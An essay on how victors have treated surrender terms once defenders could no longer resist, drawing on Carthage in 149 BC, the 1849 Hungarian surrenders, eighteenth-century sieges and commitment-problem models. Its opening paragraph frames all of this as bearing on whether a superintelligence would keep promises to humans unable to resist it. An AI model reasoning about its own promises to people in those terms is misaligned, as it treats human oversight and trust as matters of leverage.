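# How victors have treated surrender terms once resistance became impossible

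## What a surrender agreement promises and why it is hard to enforce

Surrender terms are the conditions, written or spoken, on which an army, a town or a territory gives itself up to an enemy. Older writers call such an agreement a capitulation and its clauses "articles". The defenders stop fighting and hand over their weapons or fortifications, and the victor promises something in return, most often their lives. These promises are hard to enforce because the defenders do their part at once, while the victor does most of its part later, when they can no longer fight back if it cheats. Victors have still kept many of them, though they have broken many others. The same question of whether the stronger side will keep its word arises about any promises that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, might make to people who could not resist it.

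### Carthage, 149 BC

Carthage, a trading city on the coast of what is now Tunisia, had lost two long wars to Rome and given up its war fleet and elephants under the last peace. In 149 BC Rome voted for war again. Polybius, a Greek statesman who worked with the Roman commanders, describes what followed in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*. Appian, who wrote about three centuries later, also describes it in *The Punic Wars*.

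Carthage sent envoys to Rome with full powers to act in the city's interest. The Roman forces had already set out when the envoys arrived, and they offered an unconditional surrender. The Senate answered that Carthage would keep its freedom, laws, territory and property. In exchange, it had to send three hundred sons of leading families to Sicily as hostages within thirty days and obey any orders from the consuls, Rome's two commanders. People in Carthage noticed with alarm that the answer did not mention the city itself. According to Polybius, a man named Mago told them they should have asked about that before surrendering. Appian adds that the Romans gave no security for the hostages' return, and that the Senate had privately told the consuls to follow secret instructions.

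Carthage sent the hostages early. The consuls then crossed to Utica, a neighbouring port that had gone over to Rome, and demanded every weapon in the city of Carthage. The envoys asked how they were to defend themselves against Hasdrubal, a general whom Carthage had condemned to death and who was camped nearby with 20,000 men. The consul Censorinus replied that he would take care of Hasdrubal. Wagons brought out some 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. Censorinus gave the last order only after receiving the weapons. The people must leave and settle at least ten miles from the sea, because Rome was going to raze Carthage.

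Appian writes that the envoys fell silent and considered that they had no ships, no catapults and no allies, and that their children were in Roman hands. One of them, Banno, then pleaded for the city. He said they could appeal only to words, "since we have given all other power over to you".

The city refused anyway. Its senate declared war that day, freed the slaves and begged the condemned Hasdrubal to fight for it. Men and women turned temples and open ground into workshops that, by Appian's figures, produced 100 shields, 300 swords and 1,000 catapult missiles a day. Women cut off their hair for catapult strings. The consuls delayed, perhaps because they thought they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked. They had overlooked the triple wall, about fifteen metres high, on the landward side and a field army that held most of the countryside and sent in food. Carthage held out for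 three years before the Romans took and destroyed it in 146 BC.

Both sides had judged resistance impossible, and both were wrong, at least about how long it could last. Other claims that a defender had nothing left to fight with, whether from a historian or a besieger, may also be wrong.

### Whether Rome had broken a promise

In Appian's account, Banno asked how Rome could destroy Carthage and also leave it free. Censorinus answered that Rome was keeping its word, because the people could choose a new site and live there under their own laws. He said that by "Carthage" the Romans had meant the citizens, "not the ground and buildings where you live".

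A more legal defence rested on the kind of surrender the envoys had made, which the Romans called *deditio in fidem*, giving oneself up into Rome's faith. Polybius explains that those who did this handed over their land, their cities, themselves, and even their rivers, temples and tombs, and remained "lords of nothing whatever", so anything the Senate gave back was a gift. He had told a similar story about the Aetolians, a league of Greeks who surrendered this way in 191 BC because the word "faith" led them to expect mercy.

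Modern historians dispute how far the word misled anyone. Erich Gruen argued that Greeks and Romans meant much the same thing by it and that Polybius had exaggerated. Moreno Leoni, in *The Failure of the Aetolian Deditio as a Didactic Cultural Clash*, defends Polybius, arguing that the surrender itself bound Rome to nothing further. He grants that surrendering communities often expected and received mild treatment, and that Romans often invited surrender on that understanding. Beattie (2025), in *A Macedonian Deditio*, suggests that even King Philip V of Macedon, whom Rome defeated in 197 BC, surrendered unconditionally and then received a treaty of alliance the next year. The Carthaginians therefore had some precedent for hope, but they had no promise when they surrendered.

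Greeks argued at the time about Rome's treatment of Carthage, and Polybius records their positions. Some admired Rome for removing a permanent rival. Others thought its trickery was unworthy of a republic. The most careful argument was that Rome could fairly be accused of treachery if it had offered inducements before the surrender, but was only using a right it had if the Carthaginians had already given up everything.

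That argument works reasonably well for the original surrender but badly for the hostages and the arms, which Carthage handed over after the Senate had said what the city would keep. Appian's version is worse for Rome, because there the Senate makes its offer first and Carthage gives the hostages in exchange, which makes the affair an ordinary bargain. In both versions, the clause about obeying the consuls leaves room for doubt, because a defender who accepts such a clause has agreed to terms that the victor can write later.

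### What terms cover and who can grant them

Most surrenders have promised more definite things than Rome did. Lynn, in *Leaving the Fight*, a history of surrender in Western warfare, distinguishes surrender by states, by military units and by individual soldiers, and notes that garrisons under siege account for most of the unit surrenders. The articles that a garrison or a town negotiated usually included some of the following:

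- Life. The victor gives quarter, which means sparing enemies who give up.
- Property. Townspeople keep their houses and goods, and officers perhaps their swords and horses.
- Religion. The inhabitants go on worshipping as before.
- Safe passage. The garrison leaves for its own lines and the victor does not attack it on the road.
- Parole. Prisoners go home after promising not to fight again, either for a stated time or at all.
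- Honours of war. The garrison marches out with its flags and drums, and sometimes with its arms.

Terms can also protect very few people. Late in the siege of Carthage, the Roman commander, Scipio Aemilianus, offered Hasdrubal safety for himself, his wife and children and ten other families, along with ten talents of his own money and whichever slaves he chose. According to Polybius, Scipio made the offer because consular elections were close and a successor might arrive in time to take the credit. Hasdrubal wanted the city spared and refused.

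These promises also last for different lengths of time. A promise of safe passage is fulfilled within days, but a guarantee of land or worship has no end date, so people who never signed it will have to decide whether to honour it.

An officer in the field can grant some of these terms on his own authority. Under the modern rule, the U.S. Army's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Land Warfare* (2019) explains, each side may presume that the other's commander can settle the surrender of the troops and area under him. Without that presumption, neither side could rely on the other's signature. A commander who surrenders against orders may face punishment at home, but the surrender stands. Unless his government has authorised it, he cannot cede territory permanently or agree to political terms that outlast the fighting. If he exceeds his powers, the agreement needs ratification by the authority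 above him, and superiors have sometimes annulled such agreements after the garrison had opened the gates.

The central legal rule is Article 35 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, which appears in the Treaty Series text of the *International Convention Concerning the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1910). It requires capitulations to take the rules of military honour into account, and both parties to observe them "scrupulously" once they are settled. An 1880 manual, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), already had almost the same rule for both armistices and capitulations. The U.S. Army's *Rules of Land Warfare* (1914) justified keeping faith with an enemy in general on the grounds that war would otherwise slide into excesses that end only when one or both sides are ruined.

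Article 35 lacks the remedy that Article 40 of the same regulations provides for armistices. If one party seriously violates an armistice, the other may denounce it and, in urgent cases, start fighting again at once. An armistice only suspends the fighting, so both sides still have armies. It is hard to see how Article 35 could offer a similar remedy for a broken capitulation, because the side that surrendered has no army to fight with.

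In an unconditional surrender, which besiegers used to call surrender "at discretion", the victor promises nothing. It is uncommon between states. Lynn describes the declared surrenders of Germany and Japan in 1945 as nearly unique, with Italy's in 1943 as the closest parallel. Modern law limits what the victor may do. Article 23 of the Hague Regulations forbids killing an enemy who has surrendered at discretion, and forbids announcing that there will be no quarter. The U.S. Army told its officers in 1914 that they should no longer expect to refuse quarter to a garrison taken by storm, or to a weak one that had held out uselessly, which implies that officers once had. A soldier who surrenders without terms today therefore has a legal protection that his predecessors had to bargain for, but it still depends on the victor choosing to respect it.

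### The commitment problem

Political scientists use "commitment problem" to mean the difficulty of making a believable promise when one will later have both the power and a motive to break it. Even if a besieging general sincerely intends to let the garrison go, the garrison has to guess how he will behave next week, when he holds the town, his soldiers want plunder and he may have new orders from his capital.

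Before they surrender, the defenders can still harm a besieger who breaks the agreement. They can kill more attackers, burn the stores, wreck the harbour, or hold out until the campaigning season ends. Their remaining leverage is whatever they can still withhold or destroy, and surrendering means giving it up.

The difficulty of enforcing surrender terms also hurts the victor. If the garrison does not believe a sincere offer, it fights on, and both sides suffer an assault that neither wanted. Lynn describes promises of survival, security and honour as the "pull" towards surrender, which works alongside the "push" of force. These promises work only to the extent that the enemy trusts them. The U.S. Army similarly advises its commanders that treating those who capitulate honourably gives an enemy with no chance of winning a reason to stop.

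Carthage lost its leverage in stages. The hostages gave Rome a hold over the families that governed the city, and the loss of the weapons then left those families little power to refuse the next demand. Each concession must have looked small compared with the war it might prevent, but it left Carthage with less to bargain with the next time. Splitting an exchange into steps can protect the weaker party if each side gives something up at every step, but Rome gave no hostages and withdrew no troops in return.

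### Cheap promises

Victors are much less tempted to break some promises than others. A promise is easy to keep if the victor has to give up little when it falls due. That can differ greatly from what the victor gave up by making it.

Suppose a besieger releases two thousand soldiers on parole in the middle of a war. This is a real concession when he signs, since they may break their word and fight in another regiment. If peace comes a month later, he loses nothing by leaving them alone. A guarantee of farmland to a conquered people can instead become harder to keep. The victor may give up almost nothing at signing, when nobody on its side wants the land, and a great deal thirty years later, when settlers do. We can judge whether the victor is tempted to break a promise only by what it gives up by keeping the promise at the later date. Even if that is very little, we still need to know what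 it would gain or lose by a breach.

Banno and Censorinus were in effect arguing over whether Rome could safely keep its promise. In Appian's account, Banno asked what Rome had to fear from a city whose ships, arms and elephants it already held. Censorinus replied that the harbour, dockyards and walls would always tempt the Carthaginians to recover their old power. If Banno was right, Carthage is a very discouraging example, because Rome broke a promise it could safely have kept. If Censorinus was right, the promise was risky, and Rome's conduct reveals little about how victors treat promises that carry no risk. The siege gives Censorinus some support, since Carthage was able to rearm after surrendering its weapons, but it rearmed because he had just ordered its destruction.

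Censorinus did make one promise that looks easy to keep. He said Rome would leave the tombs alone and let the Carthaginians come back to make offerings at them. The war began before anyone could find out whether he meant it.

### Gaps in the record

We cannot reliably calculate how often victors kept surrender terms from the surviving evidence. Some of its distortions make the rate look too high, and others make it look too low.

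Victors look worse in the histories than they were, because betrayals make good stories. Chroniclers wrote at length about massacres that followed a promise of safe conduct, and poets and propagandists retold them. A garrison that marched out, reached its own lines and drew its rations might get one line in a dispatch.

Victors also wrote many of those histories, which helps them. Polybius was a well-informed friend of Rome. The consul Manilius had asked for him by letter, and he set out to join the Romans in Sicily. On the way he heard that Carthage had handed over the hostages and was ready to obey, so he too thought the matter was settled and sailed home. The Carthaginians left no account of their own, and Moreno Leoni warns that nobody can now recover what they understood by Roman "faith". Even Banno's protest comes through Appian, who wrote in a tradition where, as Polybius himself remarks,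 most historians supplied each side with suitable arguments. The speech is safer to read as a later writer's idea of the Carthaginian case than as a transcript. A victor's historian can also record a breach as compliance, as anyone who accepted Censorinus's definition of "Carthage" would have to do.

The hardest distortion to correct comes from the defenders' own choices. Those who expected betrayal avoided surrendering if they could. They escaped or fought until the enemy stormed the walls, and the deaths of those who fought were recorded as the result of an assault, since there were no terms to break. Recorded surrenders therefore come disproportionately from wars in which the defenders had some reason to trust the enemy or had no alternative left. If victors kept their word in most of these cases, part of the explanation would be that defenders were good at judging whom to trust. The record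 would then offer little reassurance to defenders who had no chance to observe the victor's past conduct.

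## What the victor gains and loses by breaking terms

A victor who thinks only about advantage will keep surrender terms if breaking them would cost more than it would bring in. Written as an inequality, the victor keeps the terms when

B < N + A + F × Q × S

B is the gain from breaking the terms. N is the penalty from the victor's own side, for instance from officers who think a broken promise disgraces them. A is the penalty from outsiders, such as allies who withdraw their help. F is the number of later surrenders at stake among enemies who are still fighting, Q is how much a known breach lowers the likelihood of each one, and S is what the victor saves when a place surrenders and does not have to be stormed. The inequality is only an illustration, since nobody can measure most of these quantities and probably few generals have tried.

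The victor's gains and losses from a breach can be compared by measuring both in casualties. Suppose five enemy towns are still holding out (F = 5). News of a breach would make each of them 20 percentage points less likely to surrender (Q = 0.2), and the victor would suffer 1,000 more casualties by storming a town than by accepting its surrender (S = 1,000). On average, the breach would then force him to storm one extra town, adding 1,000 casualties (5 × 0.2 × 1,000). If plundering the town that has just surrendered is worth as much to him as avoiding 300 casualties, he keeps his word, even if nobody on his own side or abroad would object to a breach.

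That protection weakens as the besieger wins the war. With one town left, the loss from a breach falls to 200 casualties, and the same besieger now plunders, although he wants the loot no more than before. With no towns left, F is zero, so the product is zero regardless of Q and S. The product is also zero if the breach stays secret, because garrisons that never hear of it cannot react to it.

If N, A and F are all zero, any gain is enough reason for the victor to break a promise, even one that would be easy to keep. The victor might want to save a few days' rations, use a barracks that the prisoners occupy, or indulge a subordinate who wants revenge. A small B protects the defenders only if something on the other side of the inequality is larger, or if B is negative because breaking the terms is more trouble than it is worth. B can plausibly be negative, since letting several thousand disarmed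 men walk home takes very few troops, while guarding or killing them takes many.

B can also grow after the signing, most obviously when the victor's own people come to want what it promised to leave alone. Less obviously, it can grow because watching a former enemy is expensive, even when that enemy does nothing. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that a state may prefer to fight if paying for deterrence year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat altogether. Censorinus's argument about the harbour at Carthage was of this kind, since an army would have to keep watch on the harbour indefinitely.

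### Why a weaker side may fight on

The inequality omits retaliation by the defenders because it describes their position after they have handed everything over. Political scientists have studied the moment before the handover, mainly to explain why wars start.

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting destroys things both sides value, there should nearly always be a settlement both would prefer to war. He thinks sensible leaders miss it for two main reasons. They may bluff about their strength and resolve, which only they know, or they may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement because no authority stands above states to enforce it. This commitment problem can arise even if nobody is greedy or misinformed.

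Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. They cannot rely on a peaceful bargain without a sheriff to enforce it. Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible because each person can punish a cheat the next time they meet, but here the cheated person is dead and cannot retaliate. Defenders who have surrendered their weapons are in much the same position, since they have little means of punishing a victor who breaks the terms.

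His account of preventive war applies the idea to a shift in power between states. A declining state may attack a rising one, even though it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. The rising state would promise restraint to avoid the war, but it cannot bind itself to keep that promise once it is strong.

Powell's version of the model gives this in numbers. Two states divide a territory worth 1 in each period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p, and next period that probability goes up by Δ. War destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight now whenever

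Δ × (1 − d) > d

Suppose war destroys a fifth of the territory's value and each side has an even chance of winning today. If the declining state fights at once, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per period. If it waits and the rival's chance of winning climbs to 0.9, the rival can insist on what it would expect from a war, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, leaving the declining state 0.28. The declining state would then do better to fight at once, even if waiting gave it the whole territory for the first period. If the rival's chance climbs only to 0.7, waiting leaves the declining state 0.44, and the two can settle. With these figures the break-even point is a rise of 0.25, and a larger shift that comes quickly leads to war.

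Few, if any, shifts in power are larger or quicker than a surrender. When the garrison gives up its guns, the besieger's chance of winning rises to 1. In the model, the defenders can then count on at most d, the part of the prize that further fighting would destroy. Fighting disarmed people would destroy very little, so both d and the defenders' share are close to zero. Suppose a garrison has only a 5 per cent chance of holding out, and fighting would leave 0.8 of the prize. Fighting on is still worth 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the garrison, more than it could count on after disarming, so on this reasoning no garrison should ever surrender on terms.

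Thousands did surrender on terms, and many of them lived. The reasoning fails because the model contains only two parties, who care only about the territory. It leaves out later garrisons, allies and officers with scruples, so N, A and F are all zero for its victor. Surrender on terms was once a normal practice, which is some evidence that victors were seldom in quite that position.

Concessions short of surrender raise the same problem when what is conceded is a source of strength. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war that both governments had wanted to avoid. In Fearon's models, the danger depends on how sharply a concession changes the military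 odds. If the odds shift smoothly as territory changes hands, the weaker state gives ground little by little and there is no war. Powell shows that a sudden jump can lead to war, as when the territory includes a mountain pass or a river line, though the jump has to be fairly large if fighting would do heavy damage. Carthage made a concession of this sort when it handed over its catapults and armour.

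Fearon adds that a rising state can sometimes solve this problem by handing over part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let a rival take compensating territory. Surrender articles that let a garrison keep its muskets until it reached its own lines worked similarly on a small scale, because the garrison could defend itself on the road, when it most needed protection.

### When a very strong power makes a small demand

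Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, observes that states usually aim modest demands at much weaker opponents, yet the threats behind them often fail. He explains this by the weaker state's concern for its reputation. Giving in once invites further demands, so it stands to lose more than the thing it hands over. A challenger who understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, and even a state worried about its reputation would accept. Sechser argues that strong challengers are especially prone to misjudge how much the weaker state stands to lose, and so they offer too little.

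Coercion can also fail because the target doubts the promise that comes with the threat. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, divide coercion into a threat to punish refusal and an assurance of restraint if the target complies. Power makes the threat more credible but the assurance less so, and a strong state therefore also needs a reputation for restraint. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a study of thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, offers a rival explanation. It attributes failures to demands that threatened the weaker state's survival, and suggests that American leaders sometimes made such demands knowingly, because a refusal made it politically and diplomatically easier to go to war.

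Finland in 1939 fits all of these accounts, so we can't use it to tell which is right. Carthage fits the last one fairly well, since the Carthaginians refused only when Rome demanded the city itself.

Distrust harms a strong state too, just as it harms a besieger when a garrison rejects a sincere offer. The state therefore has a reason to be known for keeping its word, but only while it expects to want something from someone who could still refuse.

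### Reciprocity and who holds the prisoners

Armies at war usually hold some of each other's soldiers, so each can retaliate if its own are mistreated. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, argues that this threat is much of the reason treaties on wartime conduct work. A treaty publicly defines what counts as a violation, and the two sides then enforce it on each other.

Morrow's data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which began in 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. As New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War* explains, he divided each war into pairs of enemies, so that in the Second World War the United States and Japan make one pair and the United States and Germany another. He then rated how far each side complied on nine issues: prisoners of war, enemy wounded, civilians, the bombing of cities, chemical and biological weapons, conduct at sea,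 cultural property, declarations of war, and armistices.

Democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but ratification made no difference to the conduct of other states. When both enemies had ratified, each side's behaviour followed the other's more closely. Compliance also varied by issue and was worse where individual soldiers had more opportunity to commit violations on their own. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) writes that over the century states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, limits on attacking civilians generally failed, and the rules on prisoners worked in some wars and failed in others.

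The chemical weapons result makes sense on this account, since a government can keep gas shells locked up, whereas prisoners are taken by thousands of frightened or vengeful soldiers, often out of sight of any officer. A besieging general may therefore fail to protect a garrison he intends to protect. The inequality leaves this out because it treats the victor as a single person with a single plan.

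None of the nine issues covers compliance with surrender terms. Armistices leave both sides able to fight, although they look like the closest match on paper. The treatment of prisoners is a better comparison for what happens to people after they surrender, but most of the evidence on it comes from wars in which the losing side could still respond in some way.

Posner writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that the law restrains governments mainly through the threat of retaliation. He says they comply if the enemy's retaliation would harm them more than the violation would help them. A government whose last army has surrendered can no longer retaliate, and the victor will normally have recovered its own captured soldiers as part of the surrender. Prisoners who were protected only by the fear of retaliation are then no longer protected. Morrow's book, *Order within Anarchy*, finds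 that violations tend to occur early in wars. His theory also predicts that when the first violation comes late, the winning side is more likely to have committed it, according to New Rambler Review.

This loss of protection comes at the end of a war, which may be long after a particular surrender. A garrison that surrenders mid-war still has a government behind it, which may be holding some of the victor's men prisoner, but the last garrison to surrender has no such backing. Morrow's finding about democracies gives that last garrison slightly more hope. He reads ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply, and a state that intends to comply for its own reasons does not need an enemy with prisoners to make it do so. The statistics cannot show how long such intentions last once the enemy is helpless.

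### Two Hungarian surrenders, 1849

Hungary is a fairly good test of remaining leverage, because two parts of one army surrendered within two months of each other, one trapped in the field and the other behind intact walls. The Hungarian parliament had declared the Habsburg dynasty deposed, and Russia had sent troops to help Austria put down the revolt. In early July the main force on the upper Danube was at Komárom, a large fortress between Vienna and Pest. The Magyarságkutató Intézet's *A szabadságharc legvéresebb csatája* (2026) describes how the army split. Its commander, Artúr Görgei, nearly died in a battle there on 2 July, and his deputy, György Klapka, failed to break through the Austrian lines on 11 July. Klapka stayed at Komárom, and Görgei marched off with three corps.

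By August Görgei was caught between the Austrians and the Russians. He surrendered unconditionally to the Russians at Világos on 13 August, and they handed the prisoners over to Austria. On 6 October Austria executed thirteen Hungarian commanders at Arad, including men who had surrendered with Görgei, and the former prime minister, Lajos Batthyány, at Pest. These executions broke no surrender terms because Austria had granted none.

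Klapka was much harder to deal with. On 3 August he had led his troops out of the fortress and, according to Borsi-Kálmán, Hermann and Urbán (2000) in *A kompromisszumok embere*, nearly destroyed the besieging force and captured a great quantity of supplies. Dohnanec (2014) notes in *Posledná víťazná bitka uhorskej revolúcie* that the victory cut the link between Vienna and the Austrian army in the south. Klapka then recruited in the surrounding villages and held Komárom for more than six weeks after Világos. The Hungarian flag came down from the inner fortress on 4 October, only after long negotiations in which he obtained an amnesty for a garrison of about 30,000.

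The most obvious explanation for Klapka's terms is that he could still inflict losses on the Austrians if they tried to take the fortress. The Austrians might also have regarded the men at Arad as a special class of offender. Hermann, in *Vittek vagy nem vittek?*, records that Austria court-martialled captured Hungarian officers who had once served the emperor, although the Hungarians had released some of their own prisoners and put others to public works. But Klapka had been an imperial officer too, serving in the artillery, the Hungarian guard in Vienna and a frontier regiment, so his past alone would have put him in danger. A stronger objection to comparing the two surrenders is that Görgei surrendered to the Russians and Klapka to the Austrians. Görgei's choice may have deprived his men of the chance to bargain with the government that would decide their fate, though he had little to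 bargain with in any case.

Klapka's leverage ended when he opened the gates. The main evidence of how far Austria then kept the terms is a letter he sent from London the following February to General Haynau, the Austrian commander who had guaranteed them. The letter is printed in the appendix to *Memoirs of a Hungarian Lady*. It is one party's complaint, in a book friendly to his cause, but it is specific.

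Klapka wrote that those who left before the formal surrender easily got ordinary passports. Eight days after the surrender, when protest was useless, the rest received passports he called "warrants of exile", which obliged them to go to America and barred them from ever returning. If he was right, this is a direct test of leverage, because the garrison, the agreement and the victor were the same throughout, and the treatment got worse once the fortress had changed hands.

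He also complained that the Austrians had arrested several men whom the amnesty covered, and had summoned two others, who already held passports, on charges of high treason. The most widespread breach concerned conscription. Haynau had wanted to enlist the garrison's former regular soldiers and hussars in Austrian regiments, but had given way when the garrison refused. After the surrender the authorities called the men up anyway, and somebody evidently tried to argue that the agreement's "free withdrawal" meant only temporary leave. In the inequality, B was probably largest for this clause, because each breach gave Austria a trained soldier.

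Yet Klapka, who listed every violation he could find, did not accuse Austria of executing anyone from the garrison. Austria seems to have kept its central promise, to spare their lives, for at least those first four months. Neither leverage nor the hope of winning over other garrisons can explain this, because Komárom was the last Hungarian stronghold and F was zero for this war. Haynau had given his word in writing, which may have mattered to his fellow officers. Klapka and other exiles could publicise a massacre in London, and he warned Haynau that he would use such "moral weapons" if he got no satisfaction. Austria may also have had little to gain from killing the garrison, since it had already made examples of others at Arad and Pest and wanted the ordinary soldiers alive to serve in its own army. Revolts elsewhere in the empire might also have given it some reason to protect its reputation.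 It is unclear from the sources which of these reasons mattered most.

Klapka believed that Austria had delayed the executions until the fortress surrendered. He wrote that Austrian negotiators had told the garrison the emperor would show mercy to the other prisoners as soon as Komárom surrendered, and that his adjutant-general was already on his way to Arad to stop the death sentences. Austria carried them out two days after the flag came down. It may instead have chosen the date, 6 October, because a crowd in Vienna had killed the Austrian war minister, Count Latour, on that day the year before. But if Klapka reported the talks accurately, the garrison had surrendered partly to save the men at Arad, in return for assurances that he did not claim were part of the written agreement.

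## Reputation among those who have yet to surrender

Komárom was the last Hungarian fortress, so Haynau had no other garrison to persuade, but most besiegers had several. According to Daly's *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* (2022), armies conducted at least 115 sieges in western Europe during the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14). A governor deciding whether to surrender could often ask how the same enemy had treated the last town it besieged.

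### The practicable breach

An eighteenth-century siege usually began with a summons, in which the attacking commander invited the governor to discuss terms. The governor consulted his senior officers, and sometimes the town's leaders, and nearly always declined. The besiegers then dug trenches towards the walls and moved their guns closer. They repeated the offer as they went, but the terms tended to get worse the longer the town held out.

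Most officers thought a governor had done his duty once the besiegers' guns had opened a practicable breach, a gap wide enough for assault troops to enter, and no relief was on its way. He could then order the chamade, a drum signal asking to talk, raise a white flag and negotiate written articles. If he gave up much earlier, his own sovereign might punish him. Frederick the Great had the commander of Glatz executed after the Austrians took the fortress by surprise in 1760.

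If the governor refused to surrender once the walls were breached and the besiegers broke in, by custom they could kill the garrison and sack the town. The jurist Alberico Gentili wrote, "Cities are sacked when taken; they are not sacked when surrendered." The Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities* (2026), also by Daly, gives three traditional justifications for a sack: revenge for the men lost in the assault, plunder as a reward for the survivors, and a warning to other towns against holding out.

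The Duke of Marlborough conducted twenty-six sieges in the Low Countries, and all of them ended in negotiated surrender, which saved him a great many men. Even without a final sack, the attackers at Lille in 1708 suffered some 12,000 dead and wounded. The terms were often modest, since about half the garrisons that capitulated in Flanders became prisoners of war.

Reputation does not fully explain this. Better siege guns had made a breach harder to defend, and last stands had gone out of fashion. In 1710 Louis XIV reportedly told an over-zealous officer that playing the hero at the wrong time could make someone a laughing stock.

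The Duke of Berwick's record in Spain is harder to explain by deterrence. After his troops stormed Xativa in 1707, he had the town razed, in his words "to impress terror". Barcelona nonetheless held out against him in 1714 until his men were inside the walls. By custom he could then have killed everyone, but he promised to spare the inhabitants' lives and prevent plunder, and he kept the promise. Offering terms made sense while street fighting was still killing his soldiers, but keeping them could do little for his reputation with other towns, since this was the last major siege of the war and few were left to influence. Perhaps his sense of honour mattered more by then.

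### Why the threat needs a promise

A threat to kill those who resist is useful to a besieger only if the defenders think surrender is safer. Suppose a garrison has one chance in five of being relieved, and the besieger will otherwise storm the place. A soldier who fights on has a 72 per cent chance of dying (0.8 × 0.9) if the besieger kills nine in ten of the defenders after storming it, and an 8 per cent chance if he kills one in ten.

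Suppose the soldiers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the besieger will kill them after they surrender. They would fight on against the milder besieger and surrender to the harsher one, so the threat works. But if they put the risk of betrayal above 80 per cent, no threat will make them surrender, because fighting on gives them a one-in-five chance of relief even if the besieger would kill everyone after a successful assault.

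The Dutch revolt against Spain shows how the treatment of one town can lead others to submit or to resist. In November 1572 the Duke of Alba's army sacked Zutphen, and other rebel towns in the north-east quickly submitted. In December his troops reached Naarden, whose people believed they had obtained terms, and killed almost all of them. Haarlem, the next large town in their path, held out for seven months, and the Spanish army lost thousands of men in the siege.

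When Haarlem surrendered in July 1573, Alba had the garrison executed despite the assurances he had given. About 2,000 soldiers had their throats cut, and the rest were drowned in the river. He spared most of the townspeople in return for a large payment and seems to have regarded this as leniency. Alkmaar, which he attacked next, refused to surrender, and the Spaniards gave up the siege in October.

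Haarlem and Alkmaar had other reasons to fight, including committed rebel governments and countryside that the defenders could flood. Still, the order of events fits the idea that people submitted out of fear after the killings at Zutphen, but stopped seeing any use in submitting after those at Naarden.

### The Mongol conquests

The Mongols have a reputation for offering every city the same choice between submission and death. Their invasion of Central Asia and eastern Iran in 1220–21 is a poor test of that reputation because the chronicles disagree. Ibn al-Athir, a historian in Mosul, wrote at the time but relied on news from refugees and travellers. Juvaini, a Persian official in Mongol service, wrote a generation later with access to people who had taken part.

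| City | How it surrendered | What happened next, according to the chronicles |
|---|---|---|
| Bukhara, 1220 | The townspeople opened the gates after most of the garrison fled | The Mongols plundered the city and conscripted young men, but most inhabitants lived. They killed the soldiers who held the citadel |
| Samarkand, 1220 | Religious leaders negotiated after a few days | Many civilians lived, some after paying a ransom. The Mongols killed Turkish soldiers who had come over to them |
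| Merv, 1221 | The governor came out after receiving assurances | The Mongols killed nearly everyone except some craftsmen and children |
| Balkh, 1221 | The city submitted | Juvaini reports a general massacre. Ibn al-Athir says the Mongols spared the people |
| Herat, 1221 | The city gave in after several days of fighting | The Mongols killed the sultan's soldiers and spared the townspeople, but destroyed the city after it revolted |

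Civilians who surrendered usually fared much better than soldiers who did. Ibn al-Athir writes that the Mongols promised the Turkish troops at Samarkand safety, took their weapons and then killed them. The Mongols may have thought that men who had changed sides once would do it again. Even civilians who were "spared" could lose everything they owned and have to march in front of the Mongol army at the next siege.

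Merv is the clearest case of a massacre after a promise of safety, but the reported death tolls are not believable. Juvaini gives more than 1.3 million dead and Ibn al-Athir 700,000. Both figures are probably far more than the city could have held, even when crowded with refugees. Large numbers helped survivors convey the catastrophe, and the Mongols had no reason to correct a story that frightened their enemies.

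Even the massacre at Balkh is uncertain. A party travelling with the Chinese Daoist master Changchun passed by the city in 1222 and recorded that its inhabitants had recently rebelled and been removed. Juvaini may therefore have confused punishment for a later revolt with a betrayal at the surrender.

If the story of Merv is broadly true, it is surprising that Herat surrendered within months to the same prince, Tolui, a son of Chinggis Khan. Its people may not have known the details, or they may have heard about Merv and thought a doubtful promise was still better than being stormed, particularly after Tolui's army had destroyed Nishapur, which resisted. By the arithmetic above, a broken promise makes people fight only if it makes surrender look worse than resistance, so a sufficiently terrifying army can break some promises and still receive surrenders.

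### Fort William Henry, 1757

In August 1757 the Marquis de Montcalm, who commanded the French regular troops in Canada, besieged Fort William Henry at the southern end of Lake George in New York. He had about 6,000 French and Canadian soldiers and nearly 2,000 warriors from more than thirty Native nations, some from the western Great Lakes. The warriors were allies rather than subjects, received no wages, and expected to go home with plunder, scalps and captives.

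Lieutenant Colonel George Monro held the fort and a fortified camp beside it with about 2,300 people. General Daniel Webb, at Fort Edward a day's march to the south, wrote that he could send no help. Montcalm's scouts intercepted the letter, and Montcalm had it delivered to Monro. Monro asked for terms on 9 August, with his guns bursting and the French trenches close to the walls.

Montcalm's terms were generous. The garrison would march to Fort Edward under French escort with the honours of war, keeping its muskets, baggage and one cannon. Montcalm would look after the sick and wounded who could not travel. In return, the garrison's soldiers promised not to fight France or its allies for eighteen months, and the British were to return the French prisoners they had taken in North America.

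Before signing, Montcalm called the chiefs together, explained the terms and asked them to restrain their young men. His aide Bougainville recorded that they agreed. But the chiefs had taken no part in the negotiation, and the terms let the British leave with most of what the warriors had come for.

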